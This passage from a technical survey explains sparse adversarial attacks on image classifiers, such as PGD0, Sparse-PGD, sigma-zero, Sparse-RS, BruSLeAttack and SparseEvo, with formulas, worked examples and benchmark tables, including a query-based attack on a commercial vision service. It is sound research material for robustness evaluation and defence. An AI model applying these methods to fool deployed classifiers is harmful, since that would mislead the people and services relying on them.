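| MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
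| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 48 (untargeted) | 410 | 5,200 (least likely class) |

The better version of JSMA changed 45 pixels on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10 for an average target class. The ImageNet figures vary far more with the target. Reaching the least likely class took about 6% of the image's 89,401 pixels, which is too many to call a few-pixel attack.

Carlini and Wagner also started from a black image and made the network classify it as each digit. In the same test, JSMA had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5, but the new attack produced none. Those shapes were evidently unnecessary for the classifications, and a better search could omit the pixels JSMA had used to form them.

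Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow and now mainly of historical interest. They reported that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, and Croce and Hein later measured 300 seconds on MNIST and 283 on CIFAR-10. On Croce and Hein's networks, the attack also did worse than in the original tests, changing 46 pixels on average on MNIST and failing on 12% of the images. On CIFAR-10 it changed 17 pixels on average, while SparseFool changed 16 and took one second.

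The attack also never unfreezes a pixel. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as minimal but possibly not the minimum, meaning that the attack could not remove another pixel but a different set might have been smaller. A greedy attack that only adds pixels has a similar weakness, because it cannot remove a pixel it added earlier.

### PGD0: projecting onto k pixels

PGD0, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, keeps to a fixed budget of k pixels. Each iteration moves the current image x′ along the gradient and then projects the result:

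z = x′ + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, followed by x′ ← P_k(z).

L is the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls, and η is the total distance moved, summed over all entries. The projection P_k finds the valid image closest to z that differs from the original in at most k pixels. It first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1, then computes a gain for each pixel:

φᵢ = ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖₂² − ‖zᵢ − clip(zᵢ)‖₂²,

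where xᵢ is the pixel's original colour. The k pixels with the largest gains keep their clipped colours, and all the others return to their original ones.

Suppose only one pixel may change (k = 1), and the gradient step would raise one grey pixel from 0.95 to 1.95 and another from 0.10 to 0.70. The first pixel has the larger proposed change but can only rise to 1, so its gain is 1.00² − 0.95² ≈ 0.10. The second can rise by the full 0.60, so its gain is 0.60² = 0.36, and the projection keeps the second pixel's change.

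PGD0 gets stuck partly because the gain measures distance from the proposed image, not the effect on the classifier. A pixel outside the support returns to its original colour after every iteration, so it cannot build up a change over several steps. A pixel that has gone from black to white has a gain of 1 even if the gradient no longer moves it. To replace it, a black pixel outside the support would need a single step larger than 1. Small steps therefore leave the support unchanged. Large steps can change it, but they rely on the gradient over distances where it is often wrong. Zhong and Liu found that PGD0 was very likely to end in a local maximum of the loss, which they attributed to the non-convex budget.

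PGD0's main advantage was speed. For each pixel budget k, it took 0.06 seconds per image on MNIST and 0.19 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it was the strongest attack that Croce and Hein tested at budgets of four pixels or more. It did less well on larger images. With a budget of 100 pixels on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool.

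### Sparse-PGD: separate colours and scores

Sparse-PGD avoids PGD0's constant resetting by storing information about pixels outside the support. Zhong and Liu write the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p holds a proposed change for every colour channel of every pixel, m is a mask with a 1 for each of the k selected pixels and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An unselected pixel has no effect on the image, but its proposed change remains in p.

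The only limit on p is that each colour must stay in the valid range. This is the same kind of limit as in an L-infinity attack, so Sparse-PGD borrows that attack's update:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(g_p)),

where g_p is the gradient of the loss with respect to p, and clipping keeps x + p between 0 and 1. With the usual α = 0.25, a channel can go from black to white in four steps.

The mask is harder to update because its entries can only be 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a continuous score m̃ᵢ and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. The scores follow the gradient,

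m̃ ← m̃ + β · g_m̃ / ‖g_m̃‖₂, with g_m̃ = ∇_δL ⊙ p ⊙ σ′(m̃),

where the product is summed over each pixel's colour channels. Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, and σ′ is its slope. The true gradient would have to pass through the selection of the top k, which has no useful slope, so the formula leaves the selection out. A pixel's score rises if its proposed change would increase the loss according to the current gradient. The sigmoid does not alter the order of the scores, but it slows the updates to scores far from zero.

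### One mask update on four pixels

For a greyscale image with four pixels and a budget of two pixels, the usual setting, β = 0.25 × √(number of pixels), gives β = 0.5. The table shows made-up scores over two updates, assuming that each pixel's loss slope times its proposed change stays the same.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
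| Loss slope × proposed change | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The same × sigmoid slope | 0.021 | −0.021 | 0.073 | 0.079 |
| Score after one update | 2.09 | 0.81 | 0.63 | −0.65 |
| Score after two updates | 2.18 | 0.72 | 0.92 | −0.26 |

The mask initially selects pixels 1 and 2. The first update raises pixel 3's score and lowers pixel 2's, but pixel 2 still scores higher, so the mask doesn't change. Pixel 3 replaces pixel 2 only after the second update. Pixel 4 has the most promising change but stays out of the mask because its score started so low.

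The scores preserve progress that PGD0 would have erased, since pixel 3 needed two updates to enter the mask. But the mask can stay the same for many updates. If the selected colours have also reached their limits, the next image is identical to the last one. Sparse-PGD therefore draws new random scores for all pixels, but keeps the proposed colours, when the mask has not changed for three consecutive iterations and the attack has not succeeded.

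### Projected and unprojected gradients

Sparse-PGD comes in two versions, which differ in how they update the colours:

- projected: g_p = ∇_δL ⊙ m
- unprojected: g_p = ∇_δL ⊙ σ(m̃)

The projected gradient is zero outside the mask, so only the selected pixels change colour. The others keep the colours they had when they last left the mask, or their random initial colours if they were never in it. A pixel in a good position can therefore score poorly because its proposed colour happens to be bad.

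The unprojected gradient updates every pixel's colour. Its weights σ(m̃) do not affect the update, because they are always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign. Every channel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full α, whatever its pixel's score. A pixel then has a more suitable colour when it enters the mask, although the attack chose that colour using gradients computed on images where the pixel was unchanged.

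Zhong and Liu consider the projected version better at refining a promising set of pixels and the unprojected version better at exploring new sets. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.9% accuracy, the projected version reduced robust accuracy to 0.5% with ten pixels, and the unprojected version reduced it to 7.7%. With 20 pixels, both reduced it to zero. The unprojected version was slightly stronger on several networks trained to resist L2 attacks.

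### Which parts matter

Zhong and Liu added the parts of the projected version one at a time and, with a budget of 20 pixels, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 perturbations.

| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate colours and mask | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores | 33.9% |
| With random new scores as well | 18.1% |

Separating the colours from the mask weakened the attack until the continuous scores were added. Drawing new random scores then nearly halved the remaining accuracy. The exact timing of the draw made little difference, as accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 18.5% for waits of one to ten unchanged iterations.

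SAIF, an earlier attack by Imtiaz and colleagues, inspired Sparse-PGD and also separates colours from a mask. It updates both with the Frank-Wolfe method, which finds the best point of the allowed set according to the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. SAIF lacks Sparse-PGD's separate scores and random redraws. Zhong and Liu found that it got trapped in local optima and did poorly on networks trained to resist attacks. It left 50.0% robust accuracy on the network in the table, about the same as PGD0 without restarts.

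Sparse-PGD still relies heavily on the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* points out that it accepts every update, including those that make the attack less successful. The random redraws move it away from a support where it has stalled, but a misleading gradient can still lead it to bad pixels again.

Zhong and Liu also tested whether the perturbations work on other networks. 20-pixel perturbations made on a VGG-11 fooled a ResNet-18 in 40 to 44% of cases, compared with 28% for Sparse-RS. However, perturbations made on the ResNet-18 fooled that same network only 51 to 53% of the time, whereas in the main experiment it classified none of the attacked images correctly. The transfer test used larger steps, which may explain some of the gap.

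Sparse-PGD works well with few iterations, so developers can also use it to generate examples during adversarial training. A variant changes whole patches or rows instead of scattered pixels.

### Adjusting the budget during the search

FMN, the minimum-norm attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adjusts its budget during the search. Until its first success, it estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the margin and the gradient. After that, it reduces the budget by a small percentage when the current image is misclassified and increases it otherwise. These adjustments shrink over time, so the search settles near the boundary.

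Within each budget, FMN takes a gradient step and keeps the entries with the largest changes before clipping them to the valid range. In the PGD0 example, FMN would keep the pixel at 0.95 because its proposed change is larger, but clipping would then reduce that change to 0.05. FMN uses the same method for four norms, and Cinà and colleagues criticise it for not adjusting the method for L0.

The Brendel-Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class and follows the decision boundary towards the original, reducing the norm of the perturbation as it goes. Each step requires solving a fairly computationally demanding optimisation problem, and the attack cannot begin without a suitable starting image. On one CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues got a success rate of only 15% with the default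 start, even with no limit on the number of changes. The rate rose to 100% when they supplied misclassified images from the dataset as starting points.

### σ-zero: a smooth count with a moving threshold

σ-zero replaces the L0 norm with a smooth function that has a usable gradient:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged entry adds 0 to the sum and a large change adds almost 1. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. Reducing a change from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore barely lowers the sum, while reducing one from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by 0.82. The L1 norm falls by the same amount for any reduction of a given size, so it penalises large changes more than small ones, even though L0 counts them equally.

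The attack minimises

max(m(x + δ), 0) + [1 if the prediction is still correct] + ℓ̂₀(δ)/d,

where m is the margin and d the number of input entries. While the classifier is right, the margin dominates and the attack tries to cause an error. Once the classifier is wrong, the first two terms are zero and only the count remains, so the attack tries to make the perturbation sparser. If that restores the correct prediction, the margin takes over again. Carlini and Wagner's attack has to search for a constant c to balance the two goals, but σ-zero has no such constant.

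The smooth count does not make the perturbation sparse by itself. When Cinà and colleagues used it alone, the attack changed every entry, most of them slightly. σ-zero therefore also applies a threshold τ:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step of size η against the gradient and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than τ back to zero.
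4. Reduce η according to a fixed schedule.
5. Raise τ by 0.01 × η if the classifier is now wrong, and lower it by the same amount if it is right.
6. Save the perturbation if it causes an error with fewer changed entries than any before it.

The search begins with η = 1 and τ = 0.3, so the first step admits every entry whose slope is at least 30% of the steepest, if it has room to move that far. This can admit many entries at once, and later steps remove the weaker ones.

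Adding new entries to the perturbation becomes harder as the search goes on. An unchanged entry can move by at most η in one step, and the threshold resets it if it moves by less than τ. If τ stayed at 0.3, the attack could not add entries after roughly the first 630 of 1,000 steps. It could then only remove or adjust existing ones, unless repeated failures lowered τ again.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 networks, using the same settings for each. The table gives the median number of changed entries and the average time per image for three of the networks.

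| | CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 26 entries, 0.6 s | 52 entries, 0.2 s | 12 entries, 0.7 s |
| Brendel-Bethge, with supplied start | 16 entries, 4.7 s | 34 entries, 5.3 s | 7 entries, 232 s |
| σ-zero | 11 entries, 0.7 s | 32 entries, 0.4 s | 5 entries, 1.2 s |

σ-zero found sparser perturbations than FMN at a similar speed. Its lead over Brendel-Bethge was often small on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was up to about 200 times as fast. Since the medians count entries and include images that the network already got wrong, 11 entries may cover as few as four pixels, and the typical correctly classified image needs more changes than the median suggests.

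Cinà and colleagues also stress that σ-zero fooled every network on 100% of the images, even with only 100 steps. This shows that the search rarely fails, but it is a weak test of the attack's strength because σ-zero could change any number of entries.

### Why minimum-norm attacks can look weak at a fixed budget

Suppose a minimum-norm attack fools a network on two images by changing 4 pixels in one and 22 in the other. A fixed-budget attack changes 20 pixels in each and also fools the network on both. The minimum-norm attack has the lower average, 13 pixels against 20. But in a test that allows 20 pixels, it fails on the second image because it needs 22, so robust accuracy is 50% under the minimum-norm attack and zero under the fixed-budget attack.

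A fixed-budget attack always searches among perturbations of the permitted size, while a minimum-norm attack spends much of its time reducing perturbations that are already small enough, which does not improve its result in this test. When Cinà and colleagues compare σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, they stop it as soon as it gets within the budget. This saves time on easy images but does not give the attack more steps on hard ones.

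Near misses of this kind seem to have been common in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero left 26.7% of the images correctly classified at a budget of five pixels but only 3.2% at ten, so it needed six to ten pixels for nearly a quarter of the images. Sparse-RS, which worked to the five-pixel limit from the start, left 6.8% at that budget, although counting pixels also put σ-zero at a disadvantage.

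The handicap matters less when the pixel budget is large. With 50 pixels on ImageNet, σ-zero left 5.5 to 8.1% of the images correctly classified on four of the five networks and 37.2% on the fifth, a transformer. PGD0 left 27 to 55%, even though its search had the budget built in.

Trimming a finished perturbation to fit the pixel budget does not work well. When Zhong and Liu did this with SparseFool, its success rate dropped drastically. The attack had chosen its pixels for their combined effect, and the remaining pixels were not adjusted after the others were removed.

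## Black-box attacks by random and local search

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still use local search, which makes a small change to the current altered image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if the result is better. The one-pixel attack is similar but maintains hundreds of candidates at once, so it needs thousands of queries per image. The number of queries is the main constraint on a black-box attack, because an online service may charge for each one and a long series of nearly identical images may expose the attacker.

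### Looking near the most damaging pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began by setting single random pixels to extreme values. At their strongest setting, almost 80% of the CIFAR-10 pixels they tried changed the prediction. But these values were far outside the range allowed in a real image.

Their local search produces a valid image:

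1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random, which is about 102 on CIFAR-10.
2. Change each of these pixels separately in the current image, and query the network for the probability of the correct class.
3. Find the five pixels that lower this probability most, and change all five in the image. Stop if the network errs.
4. Take all pixels within five rows and five columns of those five as the next candidates, and return to step 2.

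The search runs for at most 150 rounds. After changing a pixel, it does not change that pixel again for the next 30 rounds. The printed algorithm sorts the pixels in the wrong direction, which would select the least damaging ones, but it is clear from the explanation that the method is meant to select the most damaging. The trial values in step 2 may lie outside the valid range, so an attacker who can only upload ordinary image files would have to modify the method.

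After the attack, which changed an average of 31 to 38 pixels, four CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 97.5 to 98.0% of the test images. These rates include images that the networks already got wrong, but the attack also succeeded on about 97% of the others. On ImageNet, one VGG network already misclassified 46% of the images. The attack raised this to 72%, so it succeeded on just under half of the images that the network had classified correctly. It changed an average of about 276 pixels.

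The five squares in step 4 contain at most 605 pixels, and successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took six to eight rounds on average, so they used at most about 4,200 queries on average. Searching near earlier successes takes fewer queries if vulnerable pixels are close together, and Vargas and Su later found that they often are. The search also found some of the pixels that an attacker with access to gradients would have chosen. On ImageNet, 23% of the pixels it changed were among the 10% with the steepest gradients, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

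### CornerSearch: test every pixel, then combine

CornerSearch, the black-box attack by Croce and Hein, tests every pixel individually before combining changes. It tries each pixel in the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. A greyscale pixel has only two extremes, so an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries. If any of these single-pixel changes fools the classifier, the attack stops.

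Otherwise it ranks the one-pixel changes by how much each favours a wrong class over the correct one. It makes one list for every wrong class and another for any wrong class. To build a larger perturbation, it draws k changes from the top N of a list, choosing the change in place i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

With N = 100, each draw picks the first change with probability 1.99% and the last with probability 0.01%. The top half of the list receives three quarters of the draws. The attack first tries a fixed number of pairs from each list, then moves on to combinations of three pixels, four pixels and so on.

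No combination depends on an earlier one, so a poor early choice cannot affect the rest of the search, and a computer can test many combinations at once. But the ranking measures each change alone. In the earlier example, with margin 1 − 0.4a − 1.5bc, features b and c would tie for last place because neither has any effect without the other. CornerSearch could still draw both by chance if they ranked in the top N, but among thousands of candidates they probably would not.

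The first stage also requires too many queries for large images. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 401,408 queries before the attack tests any pair.

### Sparse-RS: random swaps, kept only if they help

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, did away with the ranking. Their attack changes k pixels from the first query onwards and improves the set by trial and error:

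1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of these pixels, chosen at random, and replace them with the same number of unused pixels in random extreme colours. The other pixels keep their colours.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new set if the loss is lower than before, and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries.

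The loss is the margin in an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack it is the cross-entropy of the target class, which falls as that class becomes more probable.

The number of pixels swapped in step 2 shrinks on a fixed schedule. With k = 150 and a limit of 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack on ImageNet starts by swapping about 22 pixels at a time. It swaps 11 after 50 queries, 9 after 200, 6 after 1,000 and 2 after 8,000. Large swaps lower the loss quickly at first, but later they would probably remove too many useful pixels at once.

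The example in the table uses a colour image of 4 by 4 pixels, numbered 1 to 16, with a margin of 2.0. Three pixels may change. The table shows two steps, with made-up margins.

| | Changed pixels | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 red, 7 white, 12 black | 1.4 | first set |
| Step 1, two pixels swapped | 5 blue, 7 white, 9 yellow | 1.6 | rejected |
| Step 2, one pixel swapped | 2 red, 7 white, 10 cyan | 0.9 | kept |

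Step 1 replaces pixels 2 and 12 with pixels 5 and 9. The margin rises, so the attack returns to the first set. Making pixel 9 yellow might have helped on its own, but the query measured only the combined effect. Step 2 replaces pixel 12 with pixel 10, and the margin falls to 0.9, so the attack keeps this set. It then picks the next swap at random from 3 × 13 × 8 = 312 possible single swaps. To recolour a pixel, the attack must remove it from the set and later add it back in a different colour.

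### How long blind swapping takes

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* estimates the number of steps with a simple model. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are helpful, that each lowers the margin by the same amount, and that an attack on 20 pixels needs ten helpful ones. If the set already contains j of them, a random single swap adds another without losing any with probability

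(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

If the attack starts with no helpful pixels, it takes about 20 steps to find the first, 45 to get from the ninth to the tenth, and 300 to find all ten. An attack that made the same random proposals but accepted every new set, instead of keeping each improvement, would succeed at most once in about 70 million steps.

Croce and colleagues had proved the same formula for linear classifiers with binary features when every changed feature must be helpful. With the numbers above, meeting that requirement would take about 2,070 steps, nearly a third of them to find the last pixel. The model assumes that each helpful pixel gets a suitable colour. If only one of the eight extreme colours worked, finding each pixel would take eight times as many steps.

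### Results on ImageNet

The original experiments used two ordinary ImageNet networks and counted only images that the networks had classified correctly. The limit was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| | VGG-16 success | VGG-16 queries, mean and median | ResNet-50 success | ResNet-50 queries, mean and median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels, untargeted | 97.6% | 737 and 88 | 94.6% | 1,176 and 150 |
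| 150 pixels, untargeted | 100% | 171 and 25 | 100% | 359 and 49 |
| 150 pixels, targeted | 98.2% | 9,895 and 4,914 | 95.6% | 14,470 and 6,960 |

Most images needed far fewer queries than the mean, because each failure counts as the full 10,000 or 100,000 queries. On VGG-16 with 50 pixels, the 2.4% of images on which the attack failed account for about a third of the mean.

Estimating gradients from queries worked much less well. A version of PGD0 that did this succeeded on 49% and 38% of the images by changing 50 pixels. After CornerSearch, which used about 600,000 queries per image, the networks misclassified 82% and 72% of the images, including any they had got wrong before the attack. The corresponding figures for Sparse-RS were 98.2% and 95.8%, and it also did better than the white-box attacks in the same test.

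Newer attacks have since improved on these results, but robustness evaluations in 2026 still use Sparse-RS.

### Learning from earlier queries

Sparse-RS keeps no record of the swaps it rejects, so it may propose the same one again. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses the outcomes of earlier queries to decide which pixels to keep and which to try next. It gives more weight to pixels that have often been in the tested sets and have rarely entered without the loss falling. At each step, it draws both the pixels to keep and the new pixels at random, favouring those with high weights and, among new pixels, also those whose colour would change most. As in Sparse-RS, a new set replaces the old one only if the loss falls.

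BruSLeAttack also simplifies the choice of colours by randomly assigning each pixel one of eight extreme colours before the search and keeping it fixed. This restriction alone did not improve Sparse-RS. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 200 pixels and 4,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 49.9% of attempts with its usual colours and 49.2% with fixed ones. BruSLeAttack reached 57.3%, so its lead must have come from how it chose the pixels.

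BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS was larger with more pixels and smaller with more queries. With 500 pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 88.6% of attempts after 4,000 queries, compared with 69.3% for Sparse-RS. After 10,000 queries, the rates were 97.7% and 94.3%. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only one percentage point for targeted attacks with 20 pixels and 500 queries.

BruSLeAttack also did better than the one-pixel attack when both had 1,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it succeeded on 27.9% of correctly classified images with one pixel and 86.4% with five, compared with 19.5% and 62.3% for the one-pixel attack. At least 27.9% of these images were therefore vulnerable to a one-pixel change on this network. The true share is probably higher, because BruSLeAttack could choose from only 1,024 one-pixel changes, with one of the eight extreme colours available at each pixel.

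Vo and colleagues also tested both attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns an incomplete list of scores. With 250 pixels and up to 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack produced the chosen wrong label for all eight demonstration images, while Sparse-RS failed on four. This shows that such an attack is possible, but eight images are too few to estimate how often it would work.

Other score-based attacks restrict the changes differently or optimise more than one objective. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes Pixle, by Pomponi and colleagues, as rearranging a small number of pixels. The colours it inserts therefore already occur in the image. According to *RLGPA* (2026), SA-MOO, by Williams and Li, optimises both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. With two objectives there may be no single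 best perturbation. For example, one may change three pixels completely and another ten pixels slightly, so neither is better on both objectives.

All these attacks depend on accurate scores. If a defender adds noise, an attack may keep a bad swap or reject a good one. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy to 1.0% without a defence, but only to 42.6% when a defence added random noise. For Sparse-RS, the figures were 4.6% and 56.8%. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still calls BruSLeAttack the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks, and reports that its own randomised defence resisted the attack better than the other defences it tested. Changing the scores does not protect against an attacker who uses only the label.

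### Attacks that see only the label

The predicted label usually stays the same after a small change to the image, so it does not show whether the attack is getting closer to an error. Label-only sparse attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, then restore as much of the original as they can. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be the original with enough black and white pixels added to cause an error. For a targeted attack, it is a real image of the target class.

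The pointwise attack, by Schott and colleagues, picks one colour channel of one pixel at random and restores its original value. If the classifier still misclassifies the image, the attack keeps the restored value. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another.

This is very slow when the starting image is a different photograph. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 entries, so 20,000 queries can restore at most 13% of them. A pixel counts as restored only when all three of its channels have their original values again, which would be true of about 0.13³, or 0.2%, of the pixels. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, found that the median targeted perturbation still covered 99.75% of the pixels after 20,000 queries, which is very close to this estimate.

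They also tried restoring several entries per query. After 20,000 queries, the attack left an average of 35% of the pixels changed with groups of eight, 40% with groups of 16 and 52% with groups of 128. This is probably because a larger group is more likely to contain an entry that must stay changed for the attack to succeed.

Their own attack, SparseEvo, restores whole pixels and many at a time. It describes each candidate by a mask, with a 1 for each pixel taken from the starting image and a 0 for each original pixel. The search keeps ten masks and repeats three steps:

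1. Pick two masks at random and mix them, taking each entry from one or the other with equal probability.
2. Make a child that has a 1 only where both the best mask and the mixture have a 1. Then turn a small share of the remaining 1s into 0s.
3. Query the classifier. If it still errs and the child is closer to the original than the worst mask, replace the worst mask with the child.

SparseEvo measures closeness by the L2 norm because minimising the pixel count directly is NP-hard, and Vo and colleagues found the L2 norm a better substitute than the L1 norm. On ImageNet, SparseEvo reduced the median targeted perturbation to 381 pixels after 20,000 queries.

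Because of the second step, a child can differ from the best mask only by restoring more pixels to their original values. Any child that still fools the classifier is therefore at least as close to the original image as the best mask, and replaces it. Once a best mask has restored a pixel, that pixel stays restored in every later one. SparseEvo shares this weakness with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which never unfreezes a pixel.

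### Query costs at equal sparsity

The two papers by Vo and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 and vision transformer, so their results can be compared at the same number of pixels and queries. The table shows the success rates of untargeted attacks that change at most 100 pixels in correctly classified ImageNet images.

| | ResNet-50, 2,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 queries | Transformer, 2,000 queries | Transformer, 5,000 queries |
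|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo (label only) | 80% | 83% | 55% | 65% |
| Sparse-RS | 92.4% | 95.4% | 82.6% | 92.2% |
| BruSLeAttack | 96.6% | 98.6% | 84.4% | 92.6% |

The differences between SparseEvo and the other two attacks are large enough to be meaningful, even though SparseEvo's row comes from only 100 images and the other two from a different set of 500. Sparse-RS succeeded more often with 1,000 queries (88.6% and 71.2%) than SparseEvo did with 5,000. BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS nearly disappeared on the transformer.

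Seeing only the label is an even greater disadvantage in targeted attacks. On the ResNet-50, SparseEvo succeeded by changing at most about 1,000 pixels in a third of its attempts after 10,000 queries and in 98% after 20,000. BruSLeAttack succeeded in 94% of its attempts with half as many pixels and only 6,000 queries.

Croce and colleagues compared three of the searches on two MNIST classifiers that run an optimisation for every prediction, which makes their gradients impractical to compute. When the attacks could change up to 12 pixels, the classifiers misclassified 31% and 23% of 100 test images under the pointwise attack, 29% and 28% under CornerSearch, and 55% and 51% under Sparse-RS. CornerSearch and Sparse-RS each had 50,000 queries per image. Earlier tests with the pointwise attack had therefore made both classifiers look much more robust than they were.

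Several newer methods use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a strategy according to the rewards it earns. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* lists a 2024 method by Song and colleagues that attacks both classifiers and object detectors. *RLGPA* (November 2026) uses reinforcement learning in label-only attacks to plan how coarse or fine the changes should be. *SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only sparse attacks to semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, so the attacker has many predictions to change instead of one. SegPAR organises its search by class to use fewer queries.

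## Sparse changes that are hard to see or grouped into shapes

Some sparse attacks make the changed pixels harder to see by limiting how much each pixel's value can change. Others group the changed pixels into rows, patches or drawn shapes, partly because these resemble stickers and partly because a compact region might show which parts of an image the classifier relies on. Both restrictions usually force the attacker to change more pixels.

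### Changing pixels only where the image already varies

The simplest limit is the same cap on the change to every pixel. Croce and Hein found that some changes still stood out under a cap of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 or 0.05 on ImageNet, because people easily spot almost any variation in a uniform area such as a sky. So they gave each pixel its own limit.

For channel j of pixel i, their method takes the standard deviation of three values, those of the pixel and its left and right neighbours. It does the same with the neighbours above and below. The smaller of the two results sets the limit:

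σᵢⱼ = √min(horizontal deviation, vertical deviation)

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ.

Here x is the original value, y is the new one, and κ is a parameter set to 0.4 in the CIFAR-10 tests. All three channels share one λᵢ, so a pixel mainly becomes lighter or darker and roughly keeps its hue.

Suppose a channel has the value 0.5, with 0.3 and 0.7 to its left and right and 0.4 and 0.6 above and below. The standard deviation is 0.163 horizontally and 0.082 vertically, and σ is the square root of the smaller, √0.082 = 0.286. The value can change by at most 0.4 × 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.057, or about 15 of the 255 brightness steps. Without the square root, the limit would be about 4 steps.

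Now suppose the pixel lies on a vertical edge, with 0.1 to its left and 0.5 to its right, above and below. The vertical deviation is zero, so the pixel cannot change. This prevents changes along horizontal and vertical edges, where a single odd pixel would visibly break the line. Diagonal edges vary in both directions, so the attack can still change pixels there.

The local limits made the attack much weaker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 88.4% accuracy, CornerSearch reduced robust accuracy to 2.2% with ten unrestricted pixels, but only to 52.4% with up to 100 pixels under the local limits. PGD0 reduced it to 27.6% with the same limits and pixel budget. CornerSearch mostly used only a few of its 100 pixels, whereas PGD0 used them all and sometimes moved neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which made its changes easier to see. Croce and Hein judged visibility from example images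 and did not test it on viewers.

### What a cap costs in extra pixels

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, kept a uniform cap of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, and searched for the fewest changed entries under it. Their attack minimises

f(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀,

where f is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and λ is the price of changing one more entry. The search starts with a price so high that changing nothing is best, then lowers it in stages, each starting from the previous solution. After each gradient step, the attack computes the same gain as PGD0, but for single entries, and keeps every entry whose gain is above a threshold proportional to λ.

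Slightly lowering the penalty for each changed entry can suddenly add thousands of entries, so the attack limits how many it adds per stage. If the average change is well below the cap, it also changes the existing entries more before adding many new ones. On ImageNet, these two controls reduced the average perturbation from 16,343 entries to 2,889.

The finished homotopy attack succeeded on every image. Untargeted attacks changed an average of 72 entries on CIFAR-10 and 387 on ImageNet, compared with 116 and 1,128 for GreedyFool at nearly the same cap. The average change per entry was above 0.04, so most of the changed entries must have been close to the cap. A targeted attack on an ImageNet image took about 517 seconds, compared with 71 for GreedyFool.

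*AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method for removing unneeded parts of neural networks. It trains a second network alongside the perturbation. This network gives each entry of the perturbation a number between 0 and 1, and the attack multiplies the entry by that number. A penalty on the sum of these numbers favours sparse solutions, and a gradually steeper sigmoid drives each number towards 0 or 1.

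Their targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 changed an average of 131 entries at a cap of 16/255 and 320 at 8/255. On ImageNet, the average was 5,592 at 8/255 and 12,855 at 4/255. Halving the cap therefore more than doubled the number of entries, multiplying it by 2.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on ImageNet.

In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) ran their attack, ATOS, with and without a limit on brightness changes and counted the pixels it changed. ATOS mainly penalises the largest change rather than capping it. The table gives the results of untargeted attacks, which succeeded on every image.

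| | Pixels changed, no limit | Pixels changed, with penalty | Average largest change, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 6 | 48 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 98 | 739 | 0.019 |
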